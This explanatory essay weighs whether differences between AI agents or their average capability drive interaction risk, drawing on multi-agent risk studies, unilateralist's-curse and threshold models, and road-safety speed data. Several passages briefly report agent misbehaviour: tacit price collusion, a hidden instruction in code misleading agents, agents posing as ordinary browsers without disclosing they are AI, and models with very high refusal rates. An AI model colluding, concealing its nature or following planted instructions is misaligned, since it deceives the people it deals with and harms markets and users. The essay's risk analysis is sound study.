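# Variety, Average Capability and Risk Among Interacting AI Agents

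## What does it mean for AI agents to vary, and what is the risk?

AI agents are software systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement, such as writing code, answering customers, buying things on the web and trading. Many companies build them, and more and more of them act in the same places, so one agent's actions change what the next one encounters. The danger from such a population could depend on its average capability, which is how well the agents perform tasks on average. It could also depend on its behavioural heterogeneity, or spread for short, which is how much the agents differ in some trait of their behaviour. The same question is well known in road safety, where the slogan "variance kills" means that differences in speed between vehicles cause more crashes than high speed does.

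### Agents and the traits in which they differ

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, define an agent as a system that repeatedly plans a step, acts through whatever tools it has, and observes the outcome. In most current agents, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, does the planning. Software around the model turns its output into actions, feeds back the results, and can stop for a person's approval. Two products that share a model can therefore behave quite differently. Self-driving cars also work in a loop like this, though for a much narrower job.

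*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test to choose 30 widely used products to document. Each agent had to do most of a task alone, make at least three tool calls by itself, have write access to a computer and handle vague instructions. It also had to be publicly available and work off the shelf, which is a fair definition of "deployed".

Suppose two AI assistants are each told to book a table for four on Friday. The first finds a restaurant with a late-cancellation fee and asks its user before accepting. It works through one site at a time and books one table. The second accepts such terms without asking, contacts twenty restaurants within a second, holds a table at each, and cancels nineteen once its user has picked. Both users get a table, so the assistants would score the same on a capability test, even though they differ in caution, speed and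 policy.

Caution is the threshold of expected harm or uncertainty at which an agent stops, asks or declines. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks a piece of information and can either search for it or interrupt a manager. For an agent with no other work left, the best rule uses two cut-offs on the number of failed searches to determine whether it searches again or asks. The manager has limited attention, so the right choice for one agent depends on what the other agents need.

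Economists measure caution with gambles, and the same method works for language models. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of play tokens and an even-odds gamble worth 10 tokens on average. A model's certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which it is indifferent between the two, and a lower amount means more caution. When the winnings went to a person, the certainty equivalent was 9.50 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.76 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

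But a model's caution in gambles may be a poor predictor of its caution elsewhere. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested 54 models and kept the 29 that answered competently and coherently. A model's answers to a standard risk questionnaire predicted how risky its advice on people's real dilemmas was, but its lottery choices did not. Most Anthropic models looked fairly bold on the questionnaire and fairly cautious in the lotteries. "Caution" is probably several traits, so a claim about how widely it varies has to include how it was measured.

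Speed is how quickly an agent acts and reacts; on roads it means travel speed. Reid and colleagues point out that when agents act at machine speed, a failure can spread through a system before a human can step in. Speed and caution are hard to vary separately, since an agent that waits for approval is slowed by the time a person takes to give it.

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions in each situation, including the conventions it follows. Two policies can be equally good and still clash. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, on different rules of the road. One learned the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling left. Together they failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for the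 base models without this training. The comparison is imperfect because the extra training may have changed more than the convention, but the increase is large, and neither model was trained to drive worse.

### Interaction risk and its three forms

Interaction risk is the chance and size of harm from what agents do to or with each other, beyond the harm each would do alone. One assistant that holds tables at twenty restaurants is a nuisance to those restaurants, but a few hundred such assistants leave a town's restaurants fully booked and yet half empty on Friday night. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) makes the general point that a system can behave badly even when every component behaves well.

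Hammond and colleagues sort the failures by what the agents want and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal. The two drivers are an example: both wanted the ambulance to get through.

Conflict here broadly means a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but overlap. It covers any outcome where one agent could have done better without leaving the others worse off, such as a war or an exhausted fishery. In one test, language models had to share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and even the most advanced models of 2024 sustained the resource in only 54% of runs.

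Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. It usually occurs in markets. Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations, where adopting adaptive pricing software raised margins by 28% in local duopolies. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers hold prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because they arise from agents' incentives, and more capable agents are better at acting on those incentives. If they are right, whether capability reduces interaction risk depends on the type of risk, even before accounting for the spread among agents.

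Some harms fit none of the three forms. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly, each time in a different style. By the eighth rewrite, the share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text had fallen from about 96% to under 60%. The agents' goals did not conflict, but errors carried over from one rewrite to the next. Hammond and colleagues class this under "network effects", along with simultaneous failures of many agents built on one model.

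### Two comparisons inside one question

"Does spread matter more than the average?" can mean two things.

It can set the average of a trait against the spread of that same trait. Here both quantities share a unit. Mikaelson and colleagues give certainty equivalents for nine models, first with each playing for itself and then for a person. The average of the nine figures falls from about 9.6 tokens to 9.0, while the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, rises from about 0.3 to 0.7. Telling the same nine models that a person would bear the result made them a little more cautious on average and doubled the differences between them. One can then ask which shift did more to some outcome, token for token. (The figures also show that the spread of caution is no fixed property of a set of models. It moves with the task.)

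The question can also be about whether the spread of agents' behaviour matters more than their average capability, which seems to be what most people who ask it have in mind. Capability is measured as a benchmark score or as the length of task an agent can finish, and there is no common unit for converting a spread in caution, measured in tokens, into benchmark points. The claim that "spread matters more than capability" therefore means nothing until someone states how large a change in each is being compared, since different sizes can give opposite answers.

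The solution is to compare how much interaction harm realistic changes in capability and spread would add or remove. A realistic change in capability might be the step from one generation of models to the next, and one in spread might be the step from a fleet of identical agents to the mix now on sale.

Even that is awkward in practice, because a new generation rarely changes capability alone. In tests by Mikaelson and colleagues, the certainty equivalent of OpenAI's models rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1. The newer model was more capable and much less cautious. A company that upgrades half its agents therefore raises average capability, shifts average caution and widens the spread at once.

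### Spread and error correlation

People often use "diverse" both for agents that behave differently and for agents that make different mistakes, but these are separate properties. Error correlation is how far agents fail on the same cases, beyond what their separate failure rates predict. It does not measure how cautious they are. Suppose two agents each get 10% of cases wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 1% of cases. If both are wrong on 8%, their errors are strongly correlated, and a second opinion adds very little.

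The table shows how the two properties combine, for agents that review computer code before it goes into use.

| | Errors fall on different cases | Errors fall on the same cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar caution** | Reviewers from two developers raise queries at the same level of doubt. Each catches bugs that the other misses. | Two copies of one model raise queries at the same level of doubt. Both pass the same bug. |
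| **Different caution** | One reviewer queries nearly everything and the other nearly nothing. They get in each other's way, but their blind spots differ. | Two products run on one model with different approval rules. The same hidden instruction in the code misleads both. |

Real products come close to the bottom right-hand case. Staufer and colleagues describe ChatGPT Agent, which requires the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout, and HubSpot's Breeze agents, which can run in the background without approval once an event triggers them. Breeze supports only OpenAI's models, so a weakness in those models could affect both products, even though one is much more cautious than the other. An approval step may let a person catch the resulting error, but it does not prevent the model from making it.

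A monoculture is a population of agents that relies on the same or very similar models, so that its errors are correlated. Agents that start out varied may also become alike by interacting. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that many different models can be equally accurate, and treats convergence on similar behaviour as a failure that can emerge when agents work together.

### How varied are today's agents?

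AI agents vary little in their underlying models. At the end of 2025, nearly all 30 products in the Index depended on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own models. Nine of the 30 products let customers choose among model providers.

Spending follows a similar pattern. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed large companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* and put OpenAI's share of their spending on models at about 56%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, the 100 executives surveyed expected OpenAI's share to be 53% in 2026, with 18% each for Anthropic and Google. If agents were split among providers in those 2026 proportions, two agents picked at random would share a provider about 35% of the time.

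The ranking of the leading companies is less certain than the market's concentration. Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI. Okta, which manages logins for businesses, found in its own data that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in enterprise accounts in March 2026. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two companies take 70% of the market for coding tools.

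Many groups of agents are uniform because one person starts them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage three or more Codex agents at once at some point each week.

Fish and colleagues found that models vary less than people do in their attitude to risk, and that models from the same provider tend to cluster. People still notice the differences. When they compared advice from xAI's Grok 4.20 and GPT 5.6 Terra, they were about four times as likely to rate Grok's as the riskier. Mikaelson and colleagues found that the gaps between models widen as the stakes rise. With $10 million at stake, Claude Sonnet 5 would give up about 24% of a gamble's expected value for a sure payment, while Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of risk-neutral. Most newer models are closer to neutral than their predecessors.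 Claude Opus 5 is an exception, and Opus 5.5 a stronger one, with very high rates of refusal. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that leading models may be drifting towards two extremes. The evidence comes from very few models, but a population split between models that persistently gamble and models that often refuse would vary widely around an unremarkable average.

The products built on these models differ more visibly. In the Index, chat assistants typically wait for the user after each turn, while some browser agents run to the end of a task and give the user no way to step in. Developer tools ask before they edit files or run commands, while browser agents that ask at all do so mainly for logins and payments. Half of the 30 agents refer to a published safety framework, and Staufer and colleagues found none for ten. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found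 nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. They found all eight kinds for Claude Code and one each for the agents from Manus and Moonshot. A blank entry means that the developer has published nothing of that kind, though it may still do safety work it hasn't published.

Disclosure affects interaction more directly. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no default practice of telling users or third parties that they are dealing with an AI. Six present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. An agent dealing with one of these cannot adjust to its habits, because it has no way of knowing what it is dealing with.

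How often these agents meet is harder to establish. On OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many different models, agents accounted for 19% of the text processed in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). These figures cover only one platform, and they measure how much work agents do rather than how often they meet. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of OpenRouter's traffic, also warns that such data leave out enterprise systems and locally hosted models. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues surveyed companies and found that few connect agents to one another on purpose. Instead, agents meet through shared documents, calendars and codebases, and consumers' own agents have begun to deal with companies' agents as customers.

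## How can spread change risk when the average stays the same?

When agents like these do meet, the differences between them can increase the danger, reduce it or have no effect. A mean-preserving spread isolates the effect of these differences by moving the agents further apart while keeping their average the same. For example, ten booking assistants that each hold ten tables could be replaced by five that hold five and five that hold fifteen. The average is still ten, so any change in harm must come from the spread. Whether harm rises, falls or stays the same depends on how the behaviour of individual agents combines to produce a result for the group.

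### Harm that grows faster than the behaviour behind it

The simplest case needs no contact between agents at all. Let x be the number of tables an assistant holds and f(x) the harm it does. In a population with average m and standard deviation s, average harm is roughly

E[f(x)] ≈ f(m) + f''(m)s²/2

Here E is the average over all agents, and f''(m) is the curvature of f at the average, m. The curvature is positive where each extra table does more harm than the one before. The formula comes from approximating f with a parabola near m. The slope of f drops out because the agents' deviations above and below the average cancel.

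Suppose the harm an assistant does is the square of its number of tables. If every assistant has ten tables, each does 100 units of harm. If half have five and half have fifteen, the average number of tables is still ten, but average harm rises to (25 + 225)/2 = 125. If harm is instead proportional to the number of tables, the split doesn't change average harm. If each additional table adds less harm than the last, as when harm is the square root of the number of tables, the split lowers average harm from 3.16 to 3.05.

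It is realistic for the harm from holding tables to level off, since a restaurant has a limited number of them. A plausible harm curve is flat at first, then steep, then flat again. On that curve, the same spread would add harm when the average assistant holds few tables and reduce harm when the average is high, so predicting the effect of spread here requires knowing the average.

In the squared example, the assistants would also do 125 units of harm each if they all held 11.2 tables, so a standard deviation of five tables adds as much harm as 1.2 extra tables per assistant. A standard deviation of one table adds only as much harm as a twentieth of an extra table. Small differences between agents hardly matter here because the formula squares the standard deviation.

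Strictly speaking, this extra harm isn't interaction risk, because it would arise even if each assistant worked alone in its own town. But a comparison of whole populations, such as one of crash rates on different roads, can't by itself separate this harm from the harm agents cause by interfering with each other.

### Harm that depends on the gap between two agents

Suppose two agents pass work back and forth, and trouble starts when one is much faster than the other, because it sends a second request before the slower one has dealt with the first. Let x₁ and x₂ be the seconds per step of two agents picked independently from the same population. Then

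E[(x₁ − x₂)²] = 2s²

This is because each agent's time is the average plus a deviation, so subtracting one time from the other cancels the average and leaves the difference between the deviations. Squaring that difference gives two squared deviations, each averaging s², and a cross term that averages zero because the picks are independent.

If half the agents take two seconds per step and half take six, the average is four seconds and the standard deviation is two. Half of all random pairs match, and the other half differ by four seconds, a squared gap of 16. The average squared gap is therefore 8, twice the square of the standard deviation. If every agent took ten seconds longer, the average time would more than triple, but the average squared gap would still be 8. If harm depends only on this gap, the average time is irrelevant, so this is the clearest case for the view that variety is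 the danger.

The formula also covers conventions, which have no meaningful average. If one convention is scored as 0 and the other as 1, and p is the share of agents that follow the second, then the variance s² is p(1 − p), and 2s² is exactly the chance that two random agents follow different rules. When one agent in ten follows the minority rule, 18% of meetings are mismatched. When half the agents follow each rule, 50% are mismatched. Hammond and colleagues trained copies of GPT-3.5 to follow two different rules for emergency vehicles. Making every driver more skilled at its own rule would not change how often mismatches occur. Only a driver that could recognise the other's rule and adapt to it would do less harm in a mismatched meeting.

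This result depends heavily on two assumptions, the first of which is that agents meet at random. If fast agents mostly meet other fast agents, so that the speeds in a pair have a correlation of ρ, the expected squared gap shrinks to 2s²(1 − ρ). Sorting agents by speed can therefore remove the mismatch without changing any agent.

The other assumption, that harm rises smoothly with the squared gap, fails for the many systems that tolerate small gaps but break on large ones. Suppose that speeds follow a normal distribution and that agents can cope with any gap of up to three seconds. If the standard deviation is one second, about 3% of random pairs exceed that limit, and if it is two seconds, 29% do. Doubling the spread therefore multiplies the number of pairs over the limit by more than eight. As a population grows more varied, it can look safe for a long time and then quickly become dangerous.

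### One agent is enough to cause harm

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations in which any member of a group can act alone and the act affects everybody. In one of its examples, twenty nations could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits exceed the costs and releases them, so the planet cools. In a real case, Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, which many others could have done earlier. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

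Nobody in the model is selfish. Every agent wants to act only if the act is good for everyone, but each has to estimate its value. Let the true value be V, which is negative for a harmful act. Each agent sees V plus an independent random error, and it acts if the total is above zero. If p is the chance that a given agent mistakes the harmful act for a good one, the chance that at least one of N agents acts is

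P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V)^N

where F(−V) is the probability that an agent's error is too small to hide the harm. The table works this out for ten agents with normally distributed errors.

| True value of the act | Standard deviation of errors | Chance that a given agent acts | Chance that at least one of ten acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 16% | 82% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 21% |
| −2 | 1 | 2.3% | 21% |
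| −2 | 2 | 16% | 82% |

The average judgement in this group is correct, since the errors centre on zero, but this doesn't protect anyone because the most optimistic agent decides whether to act. In this model, the average and the spread affect the risk only through their ratio, which is the number of standard deviations between the average judgement and the point of action, so it makes no sense to ask which matters more. Halving the errors has the same effect as making the act twice as bad, and doubling both leaves the risk unchanged.

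The number of agents also matters. If an action has a value of −1 and the agents' errors have a standard deviation of 1, the chance that somebody acts is 16% for a lone agent and about 50% for four. With a hundred agents, the chance is 90% even if the standard deviation is only 0.5.

The spread in this model depends partly on capability. Better agents make fewer errors of judgement, so the judgements of a more capable population would also vary less. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that campaign for the welfare of AI systems, gives a simple example. If ten organisations each misjudge a harmful plan 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that none goes ahead. If outside criticism and internal checks cut the error rate to 3%, the chance rises to 74%.

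Agents that estimate equally well can still differ in caution, and these differences enter the formula just as errors do. If the differences are fixed, however, the same agent is responsible each time and can be found and restricted, whereas fresh errors make a different agent responsible each time. According to the essay, error-prone and risk-tolerant actors are the most likely both to go ahead and to carry out the plan badly, so variety among actors makes the damage worse as well as more probable.

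### Remedies for the curse and objections to it

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which agents in such situations should reduce their willingness to act alone by enough to remove the group's bias. They describe several ways to follow the principle.

Agents can pool their information before deciding. This is often slow, and sometimes sharing the information is the very act in dispute.

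Each agent can also require a higher estimated value before it acts. Bidders at auctions have a similar problem, since the winner tends to be whoever overestimated the prize the most, and sensible bidders bid less than their own estimates. In an example where the values of possible acts and the agents' errors both have a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two agents should act only if it estimates a value above 0.54, and each of four only if it estimates a value above 1. In a large group, a higher threshold prevents few good acts. If the ten agents in the table require an estimated value above 1, the chance that at least one of them does the act worth −1 falls from 82% to 21%. An act worth +1 still goes ahead 99.9% of the time, because only one of the ten has to estimate its value above the threshold.

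Agents can also keep their own opinion and let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest agent act, cuts the risk in the example to the 16% of a lone agent. A majority vote cuts it to about 0.2%, because six of the ten would have to make the same mistake independently. American microbiologists showed this kind of restraint in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could settle its safety together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference the following February.

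*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that the calculation assumes naive agents. A rational agent notices that its choice matters only if nobody else acts. If the others follow their own judgement and all hold back, they must all have seen something bad, so it should hold back too. But if every agent reasons this way, holding back carries no information, and each agent must again rely on its own judgement. Agents can escape this circle if those with a favourable impression decide at random whether to act.

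Rational agents reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. Take fifteen agents whose impressions are right 75% of the time, facing an act that is as likely to be good as bad. If the act is harmful, naive agents would do it 99% of the time. In the essay's model, rational agents act on about 15% of favourable impressions, which lowers that figure to about 43% but means they miss 18% of good acts. A majority vote errs less than 2% of the time. Rational agents also have to estimate how many others face the same choice, which an agent among strangers may not be able to do.

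Sources disagree about whether people take such strategic considerations into account in practice. The essay cites jury experiments and auction data in which people and firms did. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* cites contrary evidence from people in policy, AI research, medicine and law.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects instead to the remedy. It argues that lone dissenters, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, have done the world far more good than harm, and that a general rule of conformity would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the historical record may look this way. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of it. This reply seems right, but the formula holds even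 if the complaint is correct. If most of the acts in question are good and most people wrongly oppose them, a wide spread of judgement is an advantage, because somebody will see what the majority missed.

One commenter on that essay points out that the model assumes a shared idea of the common good. Agents that work for rival companies don't have one, and this may be the bigger problem for AI agents. The agent that goes ahead may have made no mistake and may just be the one whose owner has the most to gain. If so, neither better estimates nor shared information would stop it.

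### One agent is enough to prevent harm

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but doubts that the curse matters often. He gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that screening software also flags for possible side effects. Many others are screening molecules too, so the curse seems to be a reason for restraint. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the drug on, because later stages of testing exist to catch side effects. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, weakly regulated areas and new technologies, and in 2016 he thought future AI would involve all three.

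Patients come to harm only if the researcher is wrong and every later check also fails. If two safeguards fail independently at rates q₁ and q₂, the chance that both fail is q₁q₂, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂). The table compares two equal agents with two unequal ones that have the same average, and then with a pair that is better on average.

| Failure rates | Chance of harm if any failure is enough | Chance of harm if both must fail |
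|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 19% | 1% |
| 0.2 and 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 9.75% | 0.25% |

Spread lowers the chance that both agents fail and raises the chance that at least one fails by the same amount. If the failure rates are q + d and q − d, the chance that both fail is q² − d², and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − q)² + d². Here d² is one percentage point, so the chance that both fail drops from 1% to zero, while the chance that at least one fails rises from 19% to 20%.

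When any failure is enough, the average matters much more than the spread in this example. Halving the average nearly halves the risk, whereas the widest spread possible for two agents with this average adds one percentage point. Spread had a larger effect in the unilateralist's curse, where halving it cut the risk from 82% to 21%, because the agents there differ in their judgements. Doubling the spread of judgements raises every agent's failure rate from 2.3% to 16%, so the average rises too. In the table, the failure rates themselves differ and their average stays the same. Anyone who claims that spread is dangerous therefore has to specify the trait, because a wider spread in one trait can change the average of another.

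When an error gets through only if both checkers fail, a pair with one excellent checker protects better than two fair ones with the same average failure rate, provided that the excellent checker sees every case. If the checkers' errors are correlated, the protection is weaker than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

The drawback of this kind of safety is that an agent that can stop a bad act can usually stop a good one too. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. If ten agents with errors of 1 must all approve an act worth +1, it goes ahead only 18% of the time. Whoever designs the rule has to decide whether it is worse to allow a bad act or block a good one.

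Differences between agents can also help them get work done. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) examines when a team gains from letting its members divide their effort differently. Suppose four agents each have one unit of effort to divide among four tasks. Each task's score is the largest effort any one agent puts into it, and the team's score is its lowest task score. If all the agents divide their effort the same way, the team can score at most 0.25, with each agent putting a quarter of its effort into each task. If each agent specialises in a different task, the team scores 1. But if each task's score is instead the smallest effort any agent puts into it, specialising gains nothing. Agents that Amir and colleagues trained on these games achieved the predicted gains.

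The result is about the best score a team can reach when its differences fit the job. It doesn't guarantee that score for agents from four developers that just happen to differ. A division of labour also doesn't require different models. Amir and colleagues found that agents with identical neural networks learned to specialise once they could sense one another well enough.

### When one agent's act sets off the next

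So far, each agent has decided without watching what the others do. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) examines what happens when they do watch. In one example, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

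Suppose someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows. The riot shrinks from 100 people to one, while the average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51.

Let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is at most r. If a share r(t) is rioting at one moment, the share at the next is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], and the riot stops growing at the first point where F(r) = r. Granovetter used this rule to vary the spread of thresholds while holding the average fixed. He gave 100 people normally distributed thresholds with an average of 25. As the standard deviation increases from zero, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. As the standard deviation increases further, the number declines towards 50.

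The jump happens because a riot needs some people who will start it unprompted and enough others who will join once a few have started. At a standard deviation of 12.2, about two people start without any encouragement, and the riot stops growing at about six. At 13, nearly three people start, and the crowd never runs out of people ready to join. When the spread is much wider, more people will never join, so the riot gets smaller again.

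The average matters too. If the standard deviation stays at 12.2 and the average threshold falls from 25 to 24, the riot also takes off. But a small change in either the average or the standard deviation has a large effect only near the critical point. The average alone can still be badly misleading. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, describe a crowd in which everyone has a threshold of 1. These people are far more willing to riot than the crowd with an average of 49.5, but no riot starts because nobody will go first.

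Macy and Evtushenko also found that much of this sensitivity disappears when people occasionally deviate from their thresholds. They simulated crowds of 100 at Granovetter's critical spread. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, almost everyone rioted in about a quarter of the crowds, and the riot stalled in the rest. When people deviated about 3% of the time, every crowd ended up rioting, usually within 25 steps. Crowds of 1,000 took about ten steps, while crowds of ten stayed unpredictable. Random errors let a riot continue where there are gaps between thresholds, and they can start one in a crowd that has no natural instigator. In a large population of trading agents that each sell once enough others have sold, removing the agent most ready to sell would therefore do little to prevent a sell-off if the others sometimes sell by mistake.

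A general test can show whether spread raises or lowers risk. One list of numbers "majorizes" another if it has the same total but is more unequal, as (0.2, 0) does (0.1, 0.1). A function is Schur-convex if it never falls when its list becomes more unequal, and Schur-concave if it never rises. Amir and colleagues use these properties to work out which teams gain from specialists, and the same test works for harm. As a function of the agents' failure rates, the chance of harm is Schur-convex when any failure is enough and Schur-concave when all must fail. The size of Granovetter's riot is neither, since it rises and then falls as thresholds spread out. The effect of spread therefore depends on how individual behaviour leads to harm. Spread adds risk where the most dangerous agent determines the outcome, and reduces it where a safer agent can stop the others.

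## Are drivers who depart from the average speed more likely to crash?

Lave's slogan "variance kills" is about whole roads, but the idea comes from older studies of individual vehicles, which compared the speeds of vehicles that crashed with the speeds of the surrounding traffic. If differences in speed are dangerous in themselves, drivers well below the average speed should crash more often than drivers near it, just as drivers well above it do. If high speed is the danger, slow drivers should crash less often. Both theories predict more crashes among fast drivers, so choosing between them requires evidence on slow drivers.

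### The U-shaped curve

Solomon (1964), in *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle*, gathered the crash records of nearly 10,000 drivers on 600 miles of rural highway in 11 American states. Hidden devices recorded the speeds of 290,000 drivers on the same roads. Solomon worked out how many vehicles crashed for every 100 million miles travelled at a given speed. The table gives some of the daytime results. The average daytime speed was 52 mph.

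| Travel speed (mph) | Share of all travel | Vehicles in crashes | Vehicles in crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 or less | 0.1% | 1,183 | 43,238 |
| 38–42 | 9.0% | 558 | 223 |
| 48–52 | 25.7% | 911 | 127 |
| 63–72 | 11.1% | 259 | 84 |
| 73 or more | 1.4% | 54 | 139 |

The rate was lowest at about 65 mph, well above the average, partly because the table mixes fast roads with slow ones. When Solomon compared drivers with the average on their own road, the rate was usually lowest at 5 to 10 mph above it and rose on both sides in a rough U. At night, the fast side of the U was much steeper. Above 72 mph, the night rate was seven times the daytime rate.

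Solomon also looked at rear-end crashes between two cars. In about a third of them, the cars' speeds had differed by more than 30 mph, compared with about 1% of pairs of cars in normal traffic.

The left side of the U is less reliable than it looks, because a small error in measuring how much slow vehicles traveled would greatly change their crash rate. Vehicles at 22 mph or less did 0.1% of the daytime travel but made up 20% of the vehicles in crashes. If they had really done 1% of the travel, their crash rate would have been a tenth as high.

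According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Synthesis of Safety Research Related to Speed and Speed Management* (1998), Cirillo found the same shape on interstate freeways in 1968, using data on 2,000 vehicles in daytime crashes. But Cirillo counted only crashes between vehicles going in the same direction, which are the crashes that differences in speed are most likely to cause. This left out every fast driver who ran off the road alone. Davis, Davuluri and Pei add in *Speed as a Risk Factor in Serious Run-off-Road Crashes* that same-direction crashes on freeways tend to happen in congestion. If the comparison speeds came from free-flowing traffic, drivers in a queue would have looked unusually slow.

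### Why a driver at the median speed meets the fewest overtakings

Hauer (1971), in *Accidents, Overtaking and Speed Control*, suggested that the U-shaped curve arises because crashes are related to overtaking. Two vehicles can collide each time one passes the other, and drivers at unusual speeds are involved in more passes.

Suppose a road is 60 miles long and cars drive it at 50, 60 or 75 mph, so the trip takes 72, 60 or 48 minutes. One car of each speed enters every minute. A driver at 60 mph overtakes the 50-mph cars that entered up to 12 minutes earlier and is overtaken by the 75-mph cars that enter up to 12 minutes later. That is 12 cars each way, for a total of 24 overtakings. A driver at 50 mph overtakes nobody but is overtaken by 12 of the 60-mph cars and 24 of the 75-mph cars, for a total of 36. A driver at 75 mph overtakes 12 of the 60-mph cars and 24 of the 50-mph cars, which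 is also 36. A driver at 20 mph takes three hours and is overtaken by 360 cars.

In general, if Q cars an hour pass any point on the road, a driver at speed v is involved in

N(v) = Q × E|1/v − 1/u|

passes per mile, where u is the speed of another car picked at random at the roadside and 1/v is the time the driver takes to cover a mile.

The total number of passes is lowest when the driver travels at the median speed, with half the traffic faster and half slower. If the driver slows down enough to add a minute to the trip, an extra minute's worth of faster cars goes past, and the driver overtakes a minute's worth fewer of the slower cars. Slowing down therefore reduces the total while more than half the traffic is slower than the driver, and increases it once more than half is faster.

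This is close to the model in which harm depends only on the gap between two agents. It implies that a slow driver faces roughly the same risk as a fast one, and Hauer concluded that campaigns against speeding should warn about slow driving too. *Driver Speed Behavior on U.S. Streets and Highways* takes the same view. It reports a U-shaped curve for built-up areas, attributes it to overtaking, and recommends speed limits roughly 5 to 10 mph above the average speed.

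The formula is sound, but it gives the number of passes, not crashes. If the average speed is 52 mph and the standard deviation is 5.2 mph, a driver at 20 mph is involved in about 20 times as many passes as a driver at the average speed. Solomon estimated that the crash rate at 20 mph was about 100 times the lowest rate. Either a pass is much more dangerous when the difference in speed is large, or something besides passing raised Solomon's figure for slow drivers.

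### How a flat curve can look like a U

Solomon took the speeds of crashed vehicles from crash reports, in which police officers, the drivers or other people had estimated them. About 21% of the reports had no speed, so Solomon filled in the missing speeds using other characteristics of the driver and vehicle. Speeding drivers also had a reason to understate their speed, which would hide some of the risk of driving fast.

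According to Davis and colleagues, White and Wilson showed in 1970 that plausible errors in estimating speed could produce a U-shaped curve like Solomon's even if the true risk were the same at every speed.

Suppose that traffic speeds have a standard deviation of 8 mph and that speed has no effect on the risk of crashing. About 5% of crashed cars should have been more than 15.5 mph from the average, the same as for other cars. If estimates of the crashed cars' speeds contain random errors that also have a standard deviation of 8 mph, about 17% of those cars will seem to have been that far from the average, and too few will seem to have been near it. Cars more than 15.5 mph from the average will look more than four times as dangerous as cars within 5.5 mph of it. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 mph, they will look about six and a half times as dangerous.

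A separate problem is that Solomon measured traffic speeds away from junctions but included crashes at junctions. A driver who slowed to 10 mph to turn left and was hit from behind counted as a slow driver in a crash, while the thousands who made the same turn safely did not count as slow traffic.

Solomon knew this and guessed that up to half of the crashed vehicles at 10 to 30 mph might have been at junctions. He argued that removing them would make little difference, because halving a rate 100 times too high still leaves it 50 times too high. That is correct if his guess is correct, but he couldn't test the guess with his data.

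### The U without turning vehicles

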